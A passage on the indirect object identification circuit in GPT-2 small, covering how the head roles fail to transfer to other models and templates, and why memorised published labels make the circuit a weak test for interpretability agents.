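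The roles may not carry over to other models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium and found one active negative mover head. Unlike L10H7, it suppressed the wrong name, and it was the most important head for the logit difference. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task with only six names. A one-layer model with two heads solved it perfectly. One head promoted both names in the prompt, and the other promoted the right name while suppressing the wrong one. Solving the task evidently doesn't require separate S-inhibition heads or backups.

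The roles assigned to heads in GPT-2 small are based on a narrow set of sentence templates. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence so that both "Mary" and "John" repeated, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, and the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". When they added an extra "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The measurements in the table don't show what each head does when both names repeat.

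The circuit is also a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research because it is so well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 recites the published roles when asked about the circuit. Its answer describes L10H10 as a backup that takes over from the name movers in layer 9, but the group ablation doesn't support this. Scoring against the published labels would give an agent credit for that answer but not for running the ablation and concluding that L10H10 is a minor name mover.
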